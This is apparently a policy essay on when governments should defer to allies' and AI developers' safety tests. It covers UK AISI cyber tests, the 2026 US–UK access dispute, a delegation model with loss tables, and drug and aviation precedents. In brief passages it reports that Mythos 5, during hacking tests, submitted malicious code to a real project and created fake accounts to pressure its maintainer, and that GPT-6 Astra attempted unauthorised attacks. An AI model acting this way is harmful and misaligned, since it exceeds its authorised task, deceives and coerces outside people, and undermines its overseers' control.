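British tests can still help a state think about its own infrastructure, because UK AISI now has results for both weak and strong networks. The designers of earlier British networks planted a weak path in each one for the model to find. On 1 December, UK AISI published a much harder test, Zero Energy. It has no such path and follows many best practices in cyber defence, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

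Officials with well-run networks have much less reason now than in April to hope that the British findings apply mainly to others, although Zero Energy is still a simulation. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that the results don't reflect the models as the public uses them, because the tests were run with safeguards off.

### Why share a test at all

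Cost is a strong reason for states to rely on an ally's tests. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so twelve attempts at that price would cost about $2,000. Nearly all the expense is in the preparation. Without an ally's test, each country would have to pay for that work itself and find specialists, who are scarce everywhere.

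The work of preparing a test can also lose its value quickly. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, had solved Zero Energy in all 11 attempts that finished, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the test to last much longer. A small state that built the same test alone would have spent five months on something the best models passed immediately. The test did distinguish those models from OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

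A second tester can confirm what a developer says about its own model. UK AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Other governments could read this assessment for free, and it was stronger evidence than a second statement from OpenAI would have been.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found behaviour that matters to other countries. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), models took actions against real outsiders during the institute's hacking tests in July. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. The institute published an incident report, improved its isolation and monitoring, and investigated why the model had behaved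 this way.

In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested whether a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would attempt unauthorised attacks. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect real people. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Any government that planned to let AI agents work unsupervised could use that finding.

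The July incident also shows that government testers can make mistakes. UK AISI let models reach real people outside its tests, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer. Software projects have maintainers all over the world, so a British test could reach people in a country whose government didn't know it was taking place.

### How American decisions reach everyone else

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily let US agencies test their models for up to 30 days before release. Chatham House says some technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period.

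Ten days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

For 19 days, a hospital in Lisbon that had started to use Fable 5 had to do without it, and the Portuguese authorities could not restore its access. American customers lost access too, but their own government had made the decision, and they could turn to its courts and politicians. Foreign authorities also lost the chance to examine the models for themselves. Whether a foreign government thought Fable 5 safe or dangerous, it had no say in the loss of access, and Washington could restore access without consulting it.

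The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, citing the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The effect matters more to other states than the legal label, because if American companies wait for Washington's approval before releasing a model, those states have to wait too.

Relying on US tests would be easier to accept if other states knew what Washington was testing for. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the testing framework, which covers hacking, by its deadline. The government has not published it. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the records and sued for them, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported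 that the 132 pages it received were almost entirely blacked out. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the government was still refusing to release the information.

When an American model comes out, a foreign ministry can't tell why it was released. The testers may have found nothing worrying, they may have found something and accepted it, or the company may never have submitted the model. And because the framework covers hacking, a health ministry would learn nothing about biological weapons from a model's release, even if the company had taken part and the model had passed.

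Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of the tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, or show an attacker which weaknesses most worry the government. But the US government could publish the kinds of harm it tests for, the threshold it uses and whether a given model was tested, without revealing the test questions. UK AISI already describes its simulated networks in some detail, along with its budgets and the limits of its results.

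### The September 2026 dispute

Britain had better access than almost any other foreign state, and still lost some of it in September.

- **1 September.** Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. UK AISI did not get to test it, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did get it.
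- **9 September.** The exclusion was in the press by this date. Anthropic had given no reason, and had not linked it to what UK AISI found in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).
- **22 September.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- **24 September.** Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.
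- **25 September.** A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.
- **11 October.** The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision.
- **12 October.** Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI would keep its access.

Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request and that both companies declined to comment. Three weeks before Politico's report, Anthropic had announced that only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the US government already had a say in who got the model.

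It is less clear whether the developers submitted the models released on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had replied to a request for confirmation. OpenAI had certainly shared GPT-6 Astra, because UK AISI tested it before its public release and published the tests on 28 September.

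### Was the American reason a good one?

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the official aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This aim has some merit. When a model can find flaws in software, the people most at risk are those who have not yet fixed theirs, so even a few days' head start could help.

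But British banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. If American testers find a flaw and don't pass it on, British systems stay exposed for longer. UK AISI is a government laboratory, not an ordinary customer. It tests models under controlled conditions and advises people on how to defend themselves, so keeping a model from it does little to stop attackers. Its own lapse in July is a fair reason to ask about its security, though the US official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason.

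The official said the US wanted to go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. That reason concerns who owns the companies, so it doesn't help an ally judge how dangerous a model is. The claim about past policy is hard to check. UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits such a policy only if American testers had already finished with the model.

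The timing could also defeat the purpose of testing before release. If US agencies use their full 30 days and an ally has to wait until they finish, the ally gets the model on the day it goes on sale. The agencies would have to finish early, or the company would have to delay the launch, for British testers to find a problem in time for anyone to fix it.

The interruption also affected countries that had no part in the dispute. A government that reads UK AISI's reports depends on the institute, on the developer to give it access, and on the US government to tolerate the arrangement. When UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, every government that reads its reports also went without its test of that model.

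Chatham House warned in June that siding with the US or China does not guarantee a country access to the most advanced models in a crisis. Britain had more to bargain with than most countries would, because it is a close American ally and the companies already knew its testing institute, but its access still failed three months later.

### What access Britain has now

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House's reversal on British testing covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also relays the Telegraph's account that the reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as permission. American developers can share models with Britain early without getting into trouble with the administration, but they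 are not required to.

Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

OpenAI has shared at least one new model with UK AISI since then. According to Constantin, the institute examined GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before the company launched it. This was early access, but four days is a short time to examine a model that needed a median of 15 hours for one successful attack. UK AISI published the results on 1 December, 18 days after finishing its tests, so governments that depend on its public reports learned about the model's hacking ability only after its launch.

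It is unclear whether Anthropic has resumed sharing. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and neither model appears in the Zero Energy results. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that the institute expects to test other companies' models in future. UK AISI may have examined the Anthropic models in other ways without publishing the results, but a foreign official shouldn't assume that it did, since the last Anthropic models it is publicly known to have tested before release came out before September.

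### Would a testing law make access safer?

Britain could try to replace this voluntary arrangement with a legal duty. At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, argued that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight models, before commercial release. She wanted this to be an established requirement, comparable to safety assessment in aviation and medicine.

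The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law the next day. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his two reasons. Companies in the United States and China develop most frontier AI, so a British law would do little to restrain it. A country that legislates alone could also lose access to foreign technology, including the models it needs to defend itself against other models.

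Metreweli spoke before Reynolds, but her speech shows a weakness in his position. He objected to laws that would slow AI development, whereas she was asking for access to test finished models. UK AISI's November test took four days. Requiring a company to allow a test of that length would hardly slow it down, although a fuller test that also covered biological weapons would take longer.

September's events also weaken the claim that governments protect their access to models by keeping testing voluntary. Britain had no testing law when UK AISI was shut out of Mythos 5.1, so the voluntary approach had done little to protect its access. The EU has been able to demand access to models since August, and OpenAI and Anthropic have so far responded to its requests. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and its powers are too new to show how companies would behave if it used them to delay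 a major release.

Reynolds's argument is stronger if Washington objects. Suppose in September British law had required a test before sale, while the White House was asking companies not to provide one. A company could have satisfied both governments by keeping its model out of Britain until the American review ended. British users would then have waited longer than American ones, which is what Reynolds fears. A country with a smaller market would be even less likely to persuade the company to choose differently.

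A law tied to sales would also have failed to cover Mythos 5.1, the model that started the dispute. Anthropic offered it only to US organisations, so there was no British release on which Parliament could set a condition. A foreign developer of an open-weight model could ignore the British rule and publish the model anyway, and people in Britain could download it. UK AISI could then test the model, but only after its public release.

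Parliament may press the matter anyway. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, is among those calling for stronger oversight in Britain. The government would rather reach an international agreement on AI safety, the proposed Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the agreement to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has left open the option of acting in Britain before the talks finish.

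Some useful laws don't depend on foreign developers. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to amend Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical infrastructure would face tighter rules on reporting AI-related breaches. Those companies operate in Britain and couldn't avoid the rules by withholding a model. The government would also learn from their reports about damage to British systems, which neither UK AISI's simulated networks nor an American review can measure.

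## A test for when deference is reasonable

A government that relies on a developer or an ally gains that body's knowledge but also takes on its preferences. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an expert who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different outcome. Such an expert reports only a rough range, even if it knows the exact value. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that letting such an expert decide is better than listening to its advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

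### What it costs to defer to a biased expert

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through a simple version of the model for investors and their financial advisers. Applied to an AI model, it has four parts:

- **x** is the true risk, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst case). The developer knows x. The government knows only that every value is equally likely.
- **a** is the level of precaution on the same scale. The government would like a to equal x.
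- **b** is the developer's bias. A developer with b = 0.1 wants precautions 0.1 lower than the government would.
- **(a − x)²** is the government's loss, so an error twice as large costs four times as much.

If the government defers completely, precautions are always too low by b, and its loss is b². If it knows nothing, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is the average squared distance from 0.5, which is 1/12. If it has its own crude test that sorts models into n equal bands, it can aim for the middle of the model's band. Each band is 1/n as wide as the full scale, so the average loss falls to 1/(12n²).

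The table gives the average loss for b = 0.1. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured a developer's bias on such a scale.

| What the government does | Formula | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decides with no information | 1/12 | 0.083 |
| Hears the developer's report, then decides | 1/(12m²) + b²(m² − 1)/3, with m = 2 possible reports | 0.031 |
| Uses its own two-band test | 1/(12 × 2²) | 0.021 |
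| Defers completely | b² | 0.010 |
| Uses its own three-band test | 1/(12 × 3²) | 0.0093 |
| Defers, but sets one minimum level of precaution | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.0087 |
| Sets a separate minimum in each of three bands, then defers | b² − 4b³ | 0.006 |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that a government that listens and then decides for itself does three times worse than one that defers. If the government believed exact numbers, the developer would report a risk 0.1 too low, and if the government corrected for that, the developer would go lower still. The government can therefore believe only two reports, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", and it responds with precautions of 0.35 or 0.85. A model with a true risk of 0.65 gets precautions suited to a risk of 0.35.

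A government with a test that only separates low, medium and high risk does slightly better than one that defers to a fully informed but mildly biased expert. The smaller the expert's bias, b, the finer the test has to be to beat deferring. Two bands are enough at b = 0.2, but the government needs six at b = 0.05. Without any test, it should defer unless b is above about 0.29.

The last two rows combine deference with limits. A single legal minimum helps only with nearly harmless models, because the developer would exceed it for riskier models anyway. With a three-band test, the government can set a higher minimum for riskier models and let the developer choose any level above it. This combination does better than either the test or deference alone.

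A government can also get better information by limiting its own options. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, studied a decision-maker who rules out some decisions in advance but chooses freely among the rest, like a university that must either give a lecturer tenure or let them go. A regulator could commit to choosing among three responses to a new model, for example: no action, a public warning or a restriction on use. The developer would then gain less from slightly understating the risk, because doing so could no longer win it a slightly weaker response. Kolotilin and colleagues found that limiting options in this way can work better than full deference when the adviser's bias is larger.

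Developers also publish one report for all governments, some of which are more trusting than others. Ottaviani shows that an expert facing a mixed audience distorts the report more as the share of sceptics rises. If half the governments correct for bias, a developer with b = 0.1 would understate the risk by 0.2. The sceptics could work out the truth, but governments that took the report at face value would lose 0.04, four times what they would lose if every government did so.

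### Where AI departs from the model

The least realistic assumption is that the developer knows the true risk. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too far apart to rely on, and OpenAI could not have known the right figure either. Ottaviani allows for this with t, the chance that the expert's answer is right rather than random. The loss from deferring is then (1 − t²)/12 + b². With t = 0.9 and a bias of b = 0.1, the loss is 0.026, and more of it comes from the developer's ignorance than from its bias.

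A government's own test can also go wrong. If the three-band test gave a random band one time in ten, its loss would rise from 0.009 to 0.023. That is still slightly better than deferring to an equally fallible developer, but much worse than deferring to one that really does know. A small state with an unreliable test is therefore not necessarily the better judge.

The model also gives every level of risk the same probability, and too much precaution the same penalty as too little. Catastrophically dangerous AI models are probably rare, and underestimating one could do far more harm than delaying a harmless product. These averages therefore understate the value of a crude test that reliably identifies the most dangerous models, and overstate the value of one that carefully sorts harmless models.

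A real bias is also unlikely to be constant. A developer has little reason to understate the risk of a model far below its threshold, but a lot to lose if a valuable model just crosses it. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities fits this pattern. Deference may therefore work well for years while models are far below the threshold, then fail when a valuable one crosses it.

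The direction of the bias can also be uncertain. A developer usually benefits from a low estimate of risk, but an alarming one can advertise how powerful its model is. An ally's preferences are even harder to guess. Ottaviani finds that when an expert is equally likely to lean either way, listening and then deciding is slightly better than deferring, with a loss of 0.0087 against 0.010. This is a modest reason for governments to rely on such experts without deferring to them fully.

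Two other simplifications have opposite effects. The model covers a single decision, whereas a company that releases an AI model every few months needs regulators to believe it next time, which should make it more honest. The model also assumes the government's test is free, which Britain's Zero Energy test was not.

Rules can also give the expert a reason to learn more. Ball and Gao (2024) show that a decision-maker can sometimes do better by removing the option an uninformed expert would choose. For instance, a regulator could refuse to accept moderate safeguards for a model if the developer has not investigated its biological risk. The developer would then have to apply strict safeguards or do the research to show that the model doesn't need them.

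### What a second check adds

A second evaluator is useful only if it catches dangers that the first one misses. Suppose each misses a danger with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. At r = 0, one evaluator's miss says nothing about the other's. At r = 1, they always miss the same dangers. The chance that both miss is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The next table uses p = 0.2, again as an illustration.

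| Correlation (r) | Chance that both miss | Share of the first evaluator's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | None |

Shared tests raise r because one fault, such as an error in the software that marks virology questions, gives everyone who uses the test the same wrong score. Shared data have a similar effect, as when METR drew partly on OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Shared methods can too, as when two evaluators both use a token budget too small to show what the model can do.

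When a state chooses a second evaluator, independence can matter more than quality. If the first evaluator misses 20% of dangers, a second that misses 40% independently of the first leaves an 8% chance that both miss a given danger. A second that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves a 12% chance. A small institute might therefore add more by trying a cheap method that nobody else uses than by carefully repeating a British test.

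Nobody has published a value of r for governments' evaluations of AI models, but researchers have measured how often AI models themselves make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model answering forecasting questions were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Its suggested explanations include overlapping training data and similar training methods.

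These correlations are for forecasts, so they can't directly replace r in the formula. They still matter to a regulator that wants to use AI models to mark tests or read developers' reports, because a second AI reviewer from a different company may add little to the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so the problem could get worse just as governments rely more on such reviewers.

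A second evaluator adds false alarms even when it works as intended. If two evaluators each wrongly flag about 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, a government that acts whenever either one flags a model will act on about 19% of harmless models. A second evaluator may still be worthwhile when the risk is biological weapons, but not when the risk is minor.

Governments could also try to check two experts against each other. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a decision-maker who asks two experts and threatens that, if their answers differ, the result will be an outcome both strongly dislike. This gives both a reason to tell the truth. Such a threat would be hard to construct for AI, because a developer would oppose restrictions on its model but a rival company might welcome them.

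### How a non-expert can judge experts

A ministry without biologists has to decide which experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two approaches. A novice can try to settle the question directly, which is very unlikely to work when the experts know so much more, or judge how reliable the experts are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests, and their track records.

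A small regulator can make limited use of the arguments. It can see whether Anthropic answers the outside reviewers' objection that the model's token budget was too small, even if it can't tell whether a DNA fragment would work. Goldman suggests that an expert who keeps rebutting the other side's points, and whose own points go unanswered, probably knows more. He also warns that a quick, polished reply may show only debating skill, which a large company can buy.

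Agreement among experts is easy to overvalue. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if, given what the first expert believes, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Ten ministries that cite the same UK AISI report therefore count as one opinion. A regulator can often find out whether ministries are repeating the same source by asking each one what it tested.

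Assessments of expertise are less useful for AI than for accountancy because the AI profession is so new. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would help.

An expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to check. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to make a reader cautious. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to spot. Most people who can test frontier models depend on developers for access, so a regulator can't assume that testers are neutral just because they work for another organisation.

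Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether the prediction was right. Many claims about AI can also be checked later. Anthropic's descriptions of its biological filters and of its isolated test environments both turned out to be wrong, and a ministry can record that without technical staff. It should also record that the company reported both errors itself.

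The absence of disasters is much weaker evidence. A company whose releases each carried a 3% chance of catastrophe would still be more likely than not to get through twenty releases without one. A regulator learns more from checking frequent, smaller claims, such as whether a filter was switched on, whether a test lasted as long as its designers expected, or whether outsiders later found an ability the developer had missed.

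### Seven conditions, applied to four arrangements

Deference is more reasonable when these conditions hold:

- **Aligned interests.** The other body wants roughly the same level of precaution, so b is small.
- **A track record.** Its earlier judgments have been right in cases that outsiders could check.
- **Inspectable evidence.** The government, or someone it trusts, can examine the grounds for the judgment.
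- **Similar exposure.** The same model would do similar harm in both places. The delegation model takes this for granted by using one x for everybody.
- **Reversible decisions.** The government can correct a mistake before it does lasting damage.
- **A right to depart.** The government can stop following the judgment without anyone's permission.
- **Continued access.** The judgment, and the model it concerns, will still be available when the government next needs them.

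When a company's evidence can be verified, the government can also learn from what the company withholds, because a developer with reassuring results has every reason to show them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes experts whose claims nobody can check from those who can withhold information but can't lie. The losses in the first table are for claims that nobody can check.

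Of these conditions, economists would be most likely to question the right to depart from the expert's judgment. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert that expects to be overruled has more reason to distort its report. This objection is serious for the EU because developers have to plan for its reaction. It matters much less for Latvia, since no company is likely to rewrite a system card because of what Latvia might do. The conflict of interest is also fixed in Dessein's model, whereas a real developer can come under new commercial pressure after a government has agreed to follow its judgment.

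| Condition | A developer's threshold | A developer's test | A foreign control list | An ally's release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned interests | Weak: a stricter threshold can delay sales | Partly: the company needs to know what its model can do, but a bad result is expensive | Partly: states share security aims but have different industries and rivals | Partly: both fear attacks, but the ally protects its own systems first |
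| Track record | Weak: companies have reworded thresholds close to launches | Mixed: outside testers mostly agree with the results, but some accounts of safeguards were wrong | Long for control lists, short for AI chips | Short: the American testing framework dates from 2026 |
| Inspectable evidence | Partly: the wording is public, but the reasons for it often are not | Partly: scores are public, but many tasks and the experts' work are not | Mostly: officials can redo the calculation, though not the choice of 6,000 | Weak: Washington has not published its tests |
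| Similar exposure | Often not: a small country could suffer a catastrophe below the threshold | Yes for the model's ability, no for the harm it could do locally | Partly: the chip is the same, but the buyers and trade routes differ | Partly: the software is often the same, but the speed of repairs differs |
| Reversible decisions | Mostly: the state can amend its own rule | Partly: it can add restrictions, but nobody can recall published weights | Partly: it can refuse the next licence, but not retrieve a chip | Partly: it can restrict use at home, but not undo a release elsewhere |
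| Right to depart | Yes, if the law lets the regulator reject the threshold | Yes | Not for an EU state and Annex I; yes for a list that a state copied voluntarily | Partly: it can be stricter, but can't obtain a model that the ally holds back |
| Continued access | Partly: the text is public, but the company can replace it | Uncertain outside the EU, which can demand access | Yes: the list is published law | No, as Britain found in September 2026 |

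Strength in some of these conditions can make up for weakness in others. A government can accept a fairly biased source if it can inspect the evidence, and a source with no track record if it can easily reverse the decision. When a mistake would be irreversible, as with a model whose weights anyone can download, the government should seek both good evidence and an independent second check.

The foreign control list does best, largely because a ministry can do the measuring itself and judge the cut-off separately.

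A government can rely on a developer's test for ordinary risks, but for catastrophic risks it also needs a check that doesn't share the developer's methods or data.

Developers' thresholds do worst on interests, which matters because a threshold also determines how much risk the public must bear. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) considers letting an AI system set thresholds, but its lesson from administrative law also applies to companies. Delegation can be reasonable if the government gives clear enough guidance and the delegate follows a required process. California's SB 53 requires a process but sets no minimum standard. A state could fill that gap by specifying the unacceptable outcome, such as a number of deaths, and letting developers describe the AI abilities that would lead to it.

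An ally's decision to release a model is the weakest basis for judging its risk, though a small state often can't avoid the effects of the release. A ministry should prepare for those effects without taking the release as evidence that the model is safe.

### Two objections

One objection is that developers know so much more than governments that their bias hardly matters. The model gives this considerable support, since a government with no information should defer even to an expert whose bias covers a quarter of the scale. A minister who has a hunch but no test to back it should therefore not overrule Anthropic's biologists. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that people can rationally delegate particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI system if it is accurate enough.

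But few governments have to choose between complete deference and complete ignorance. A test with three reliable bands does as well as a developer with a bias of 0.1, and combining the two does better than either. Developers also have an advantage only in judging their own models, not in judging a foreign country's hospitals or how much danger its people will tolerate. The objection therefore gives governments good reason to defer on measurement, but little reason to defer on everything else.

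The philosopher Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, includes two conditions. First, people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding alone. Second, acting well on those reasons matters more in this case than deciding for oneself, which Raz calls the independence condition. Those who think a sovereign state must always form its own judgment would deny that a state's deference can meet this second condition.

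The independence condition protects sovereignty without extending it to every technical question. Citizens have a strong claim that their own institutions should decide how much pandemic risk is acceptable, but they have little reason to care whether a Latvian or a British official measured how well a model answers virology questions, as long as the measurement is accurate. In the illustration, the citizens of a state that insisted on deciding with no information would bear a loss of 0.083, about eight times the loss from deferring.

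Sovereignty gives a state a good reason to keep some expertise even where deference works well. A ministry that has deferred to one developer for years may have nobody left who would notice that the developer had become less careful. The ministry would still have the legal right to depart from the developer's judgment, but it would have no way of knowing when to do so.

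## What medicines, aviation and banking show about relying on others

Governments have relied on foreign drug regulators and aviation authorities for decades, and since 2007 bank supervisors have let many large banks estimate their own risks. In each field, governments relied on someone who knew more than they did, as AI developers do now. Investigators and economists have studied the results in much more detail than is yet possible for AI.

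### Medicines: using a foreign assessment

Regulators of medical products rely on one another to different degrees. WHO supports reliance as a general principle in its *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). It wants national regulators to save their effort for work that no foreign authority can do for them, such as tracking side effects, checking products on the market and overseeing local factories.

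| Level | What the regulators do | Who decides whether the medicine goes on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Work-sharing | They divide one review between them | Each regulator separately |
| Reliance on an assessment | One reads another's report and checks only some points itself | The relying regulator |
| Regional reliance | A joint body assesses the medicine for several countries | Each country, or one authority for all of them |
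| Recognition | One accepts another's decision as sufficient | In practice, the foreign regulator |

Before a country recognises foreign decisions on medicines, it has to establish that the foreign rules meet its own requirements, because it won't examine each medicine again. Relying on a foreign assessment is a less drastic step than recognising a decision.

When another country has already approved a medicine, Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, can rely on that country's assessment. Article 13 of the Therapeutic Products Act, as translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 15 December 2000 on Medicinal Products and Medical Devices* (2000), requires Swissmedic to consider foreign test results if the other country's controls are equivalent.

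Swissmedic (2024) requires the company to submit the final version of the file that the foreign authority approved. The company must also submit every change the authority has approved since, with a comparison of the old and new versions and the final assessment report. Swissmedic asks for further documents that depend on the foreign country and its procedure. These rules stop a company from giving a small regulator a tidier file than it gave a large one, and ensure that the foreign report and the Swiss application describe the same product.

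Sometimes the foreign authority has attached conditions the company has not yet met, such as finishing another trial. Swissmedic usually imposes the same conditions, and a company that wants an exemption must wait for the foreign authority's decision. Swissmedic therefore defers heavily on this point, though it still approves the Swiss product information and monitors the medicine once Swiss patients take it.

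Swissmedic is legally free to disagree with a foreign authority. In February 2021, five days after the EU authorised AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, Swissmedic declined to approve it on the data then available and asked for results from a further trial. Swissmedic had reviewed the vaccine's data itself rather than through Article 13, so its staff knew the data well. Switzerland also had other vaccines, which made waiting less harmful, and its large drug industry gives it more expertise than most countries of nine million people have.

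Reliance can be fast. WHO reports that under a similar scheme for diagnostic tests, which 41 national regulators had joined by late 2025, countries registered 38 products in an average of 71 days. The average doesn't show how long these regulators would have taken alone, or whether they would have decided the same way, but few small agencies could review a complete file from scratch in that time.

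The system depends on the relying regulator seeing the detailed reports, which contain trade secrets. In a related scheme for medicines, the manufacturer decides whether these reports can be shared (WHO, 2018). Manufacturers have good reason to agree because the scheme gets their products registered sooner.

Medicines regulators can also rely on each other more easily because companies file in a common technical format and the requirements are stable. In March 2026, Swissmedic clarified the wording of its Article 13 guidance without changing what applicants must do, according to *Swissmedic* (2026), a note by the law firm Walder Wyss. WHO has a mandate to evaluate how well national regulators perform, so a country that relies on another's regulator can look for evidence beyond its reputation.

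Medical devices are closer to AI in that companies develop them quickly and hospitals adopt them quickly. IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators, still sees relying on trusted partners as a way to cope with scarce staff.

### Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of the checks on a new aircraft to its manufacturer. Other countries then validate the American certificate, meaning they approve the aircraft after a more limited review of their own. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA relied on Boeing, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, relied on the FAA.

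The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilots' command. It used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

| Date | What happened | How the authorities responded |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Boeing finished the certification process | The FAA certified the aircraft and EASA validated the certificate |
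| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people | On 7 November the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots, and EASA adopted the order the same day |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people | China stopped flights on 11 March, EASA on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March |
| 20 November 2020 | Boeing had modified the aircraft | The FAA published its final approval |
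| 27 January 2021 | EASA finished its separate review | EASA allowed flights again, on conditions |

The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans on its behalf, and later delegated more. This figure comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too. Boeing's unit for delegated work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

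The reviewers complained that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. Boeing first designed the software for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the extension, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The reviewers did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

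Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation as a "major" failure, which allowed a less rigorous analysis than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating would have. The joint reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

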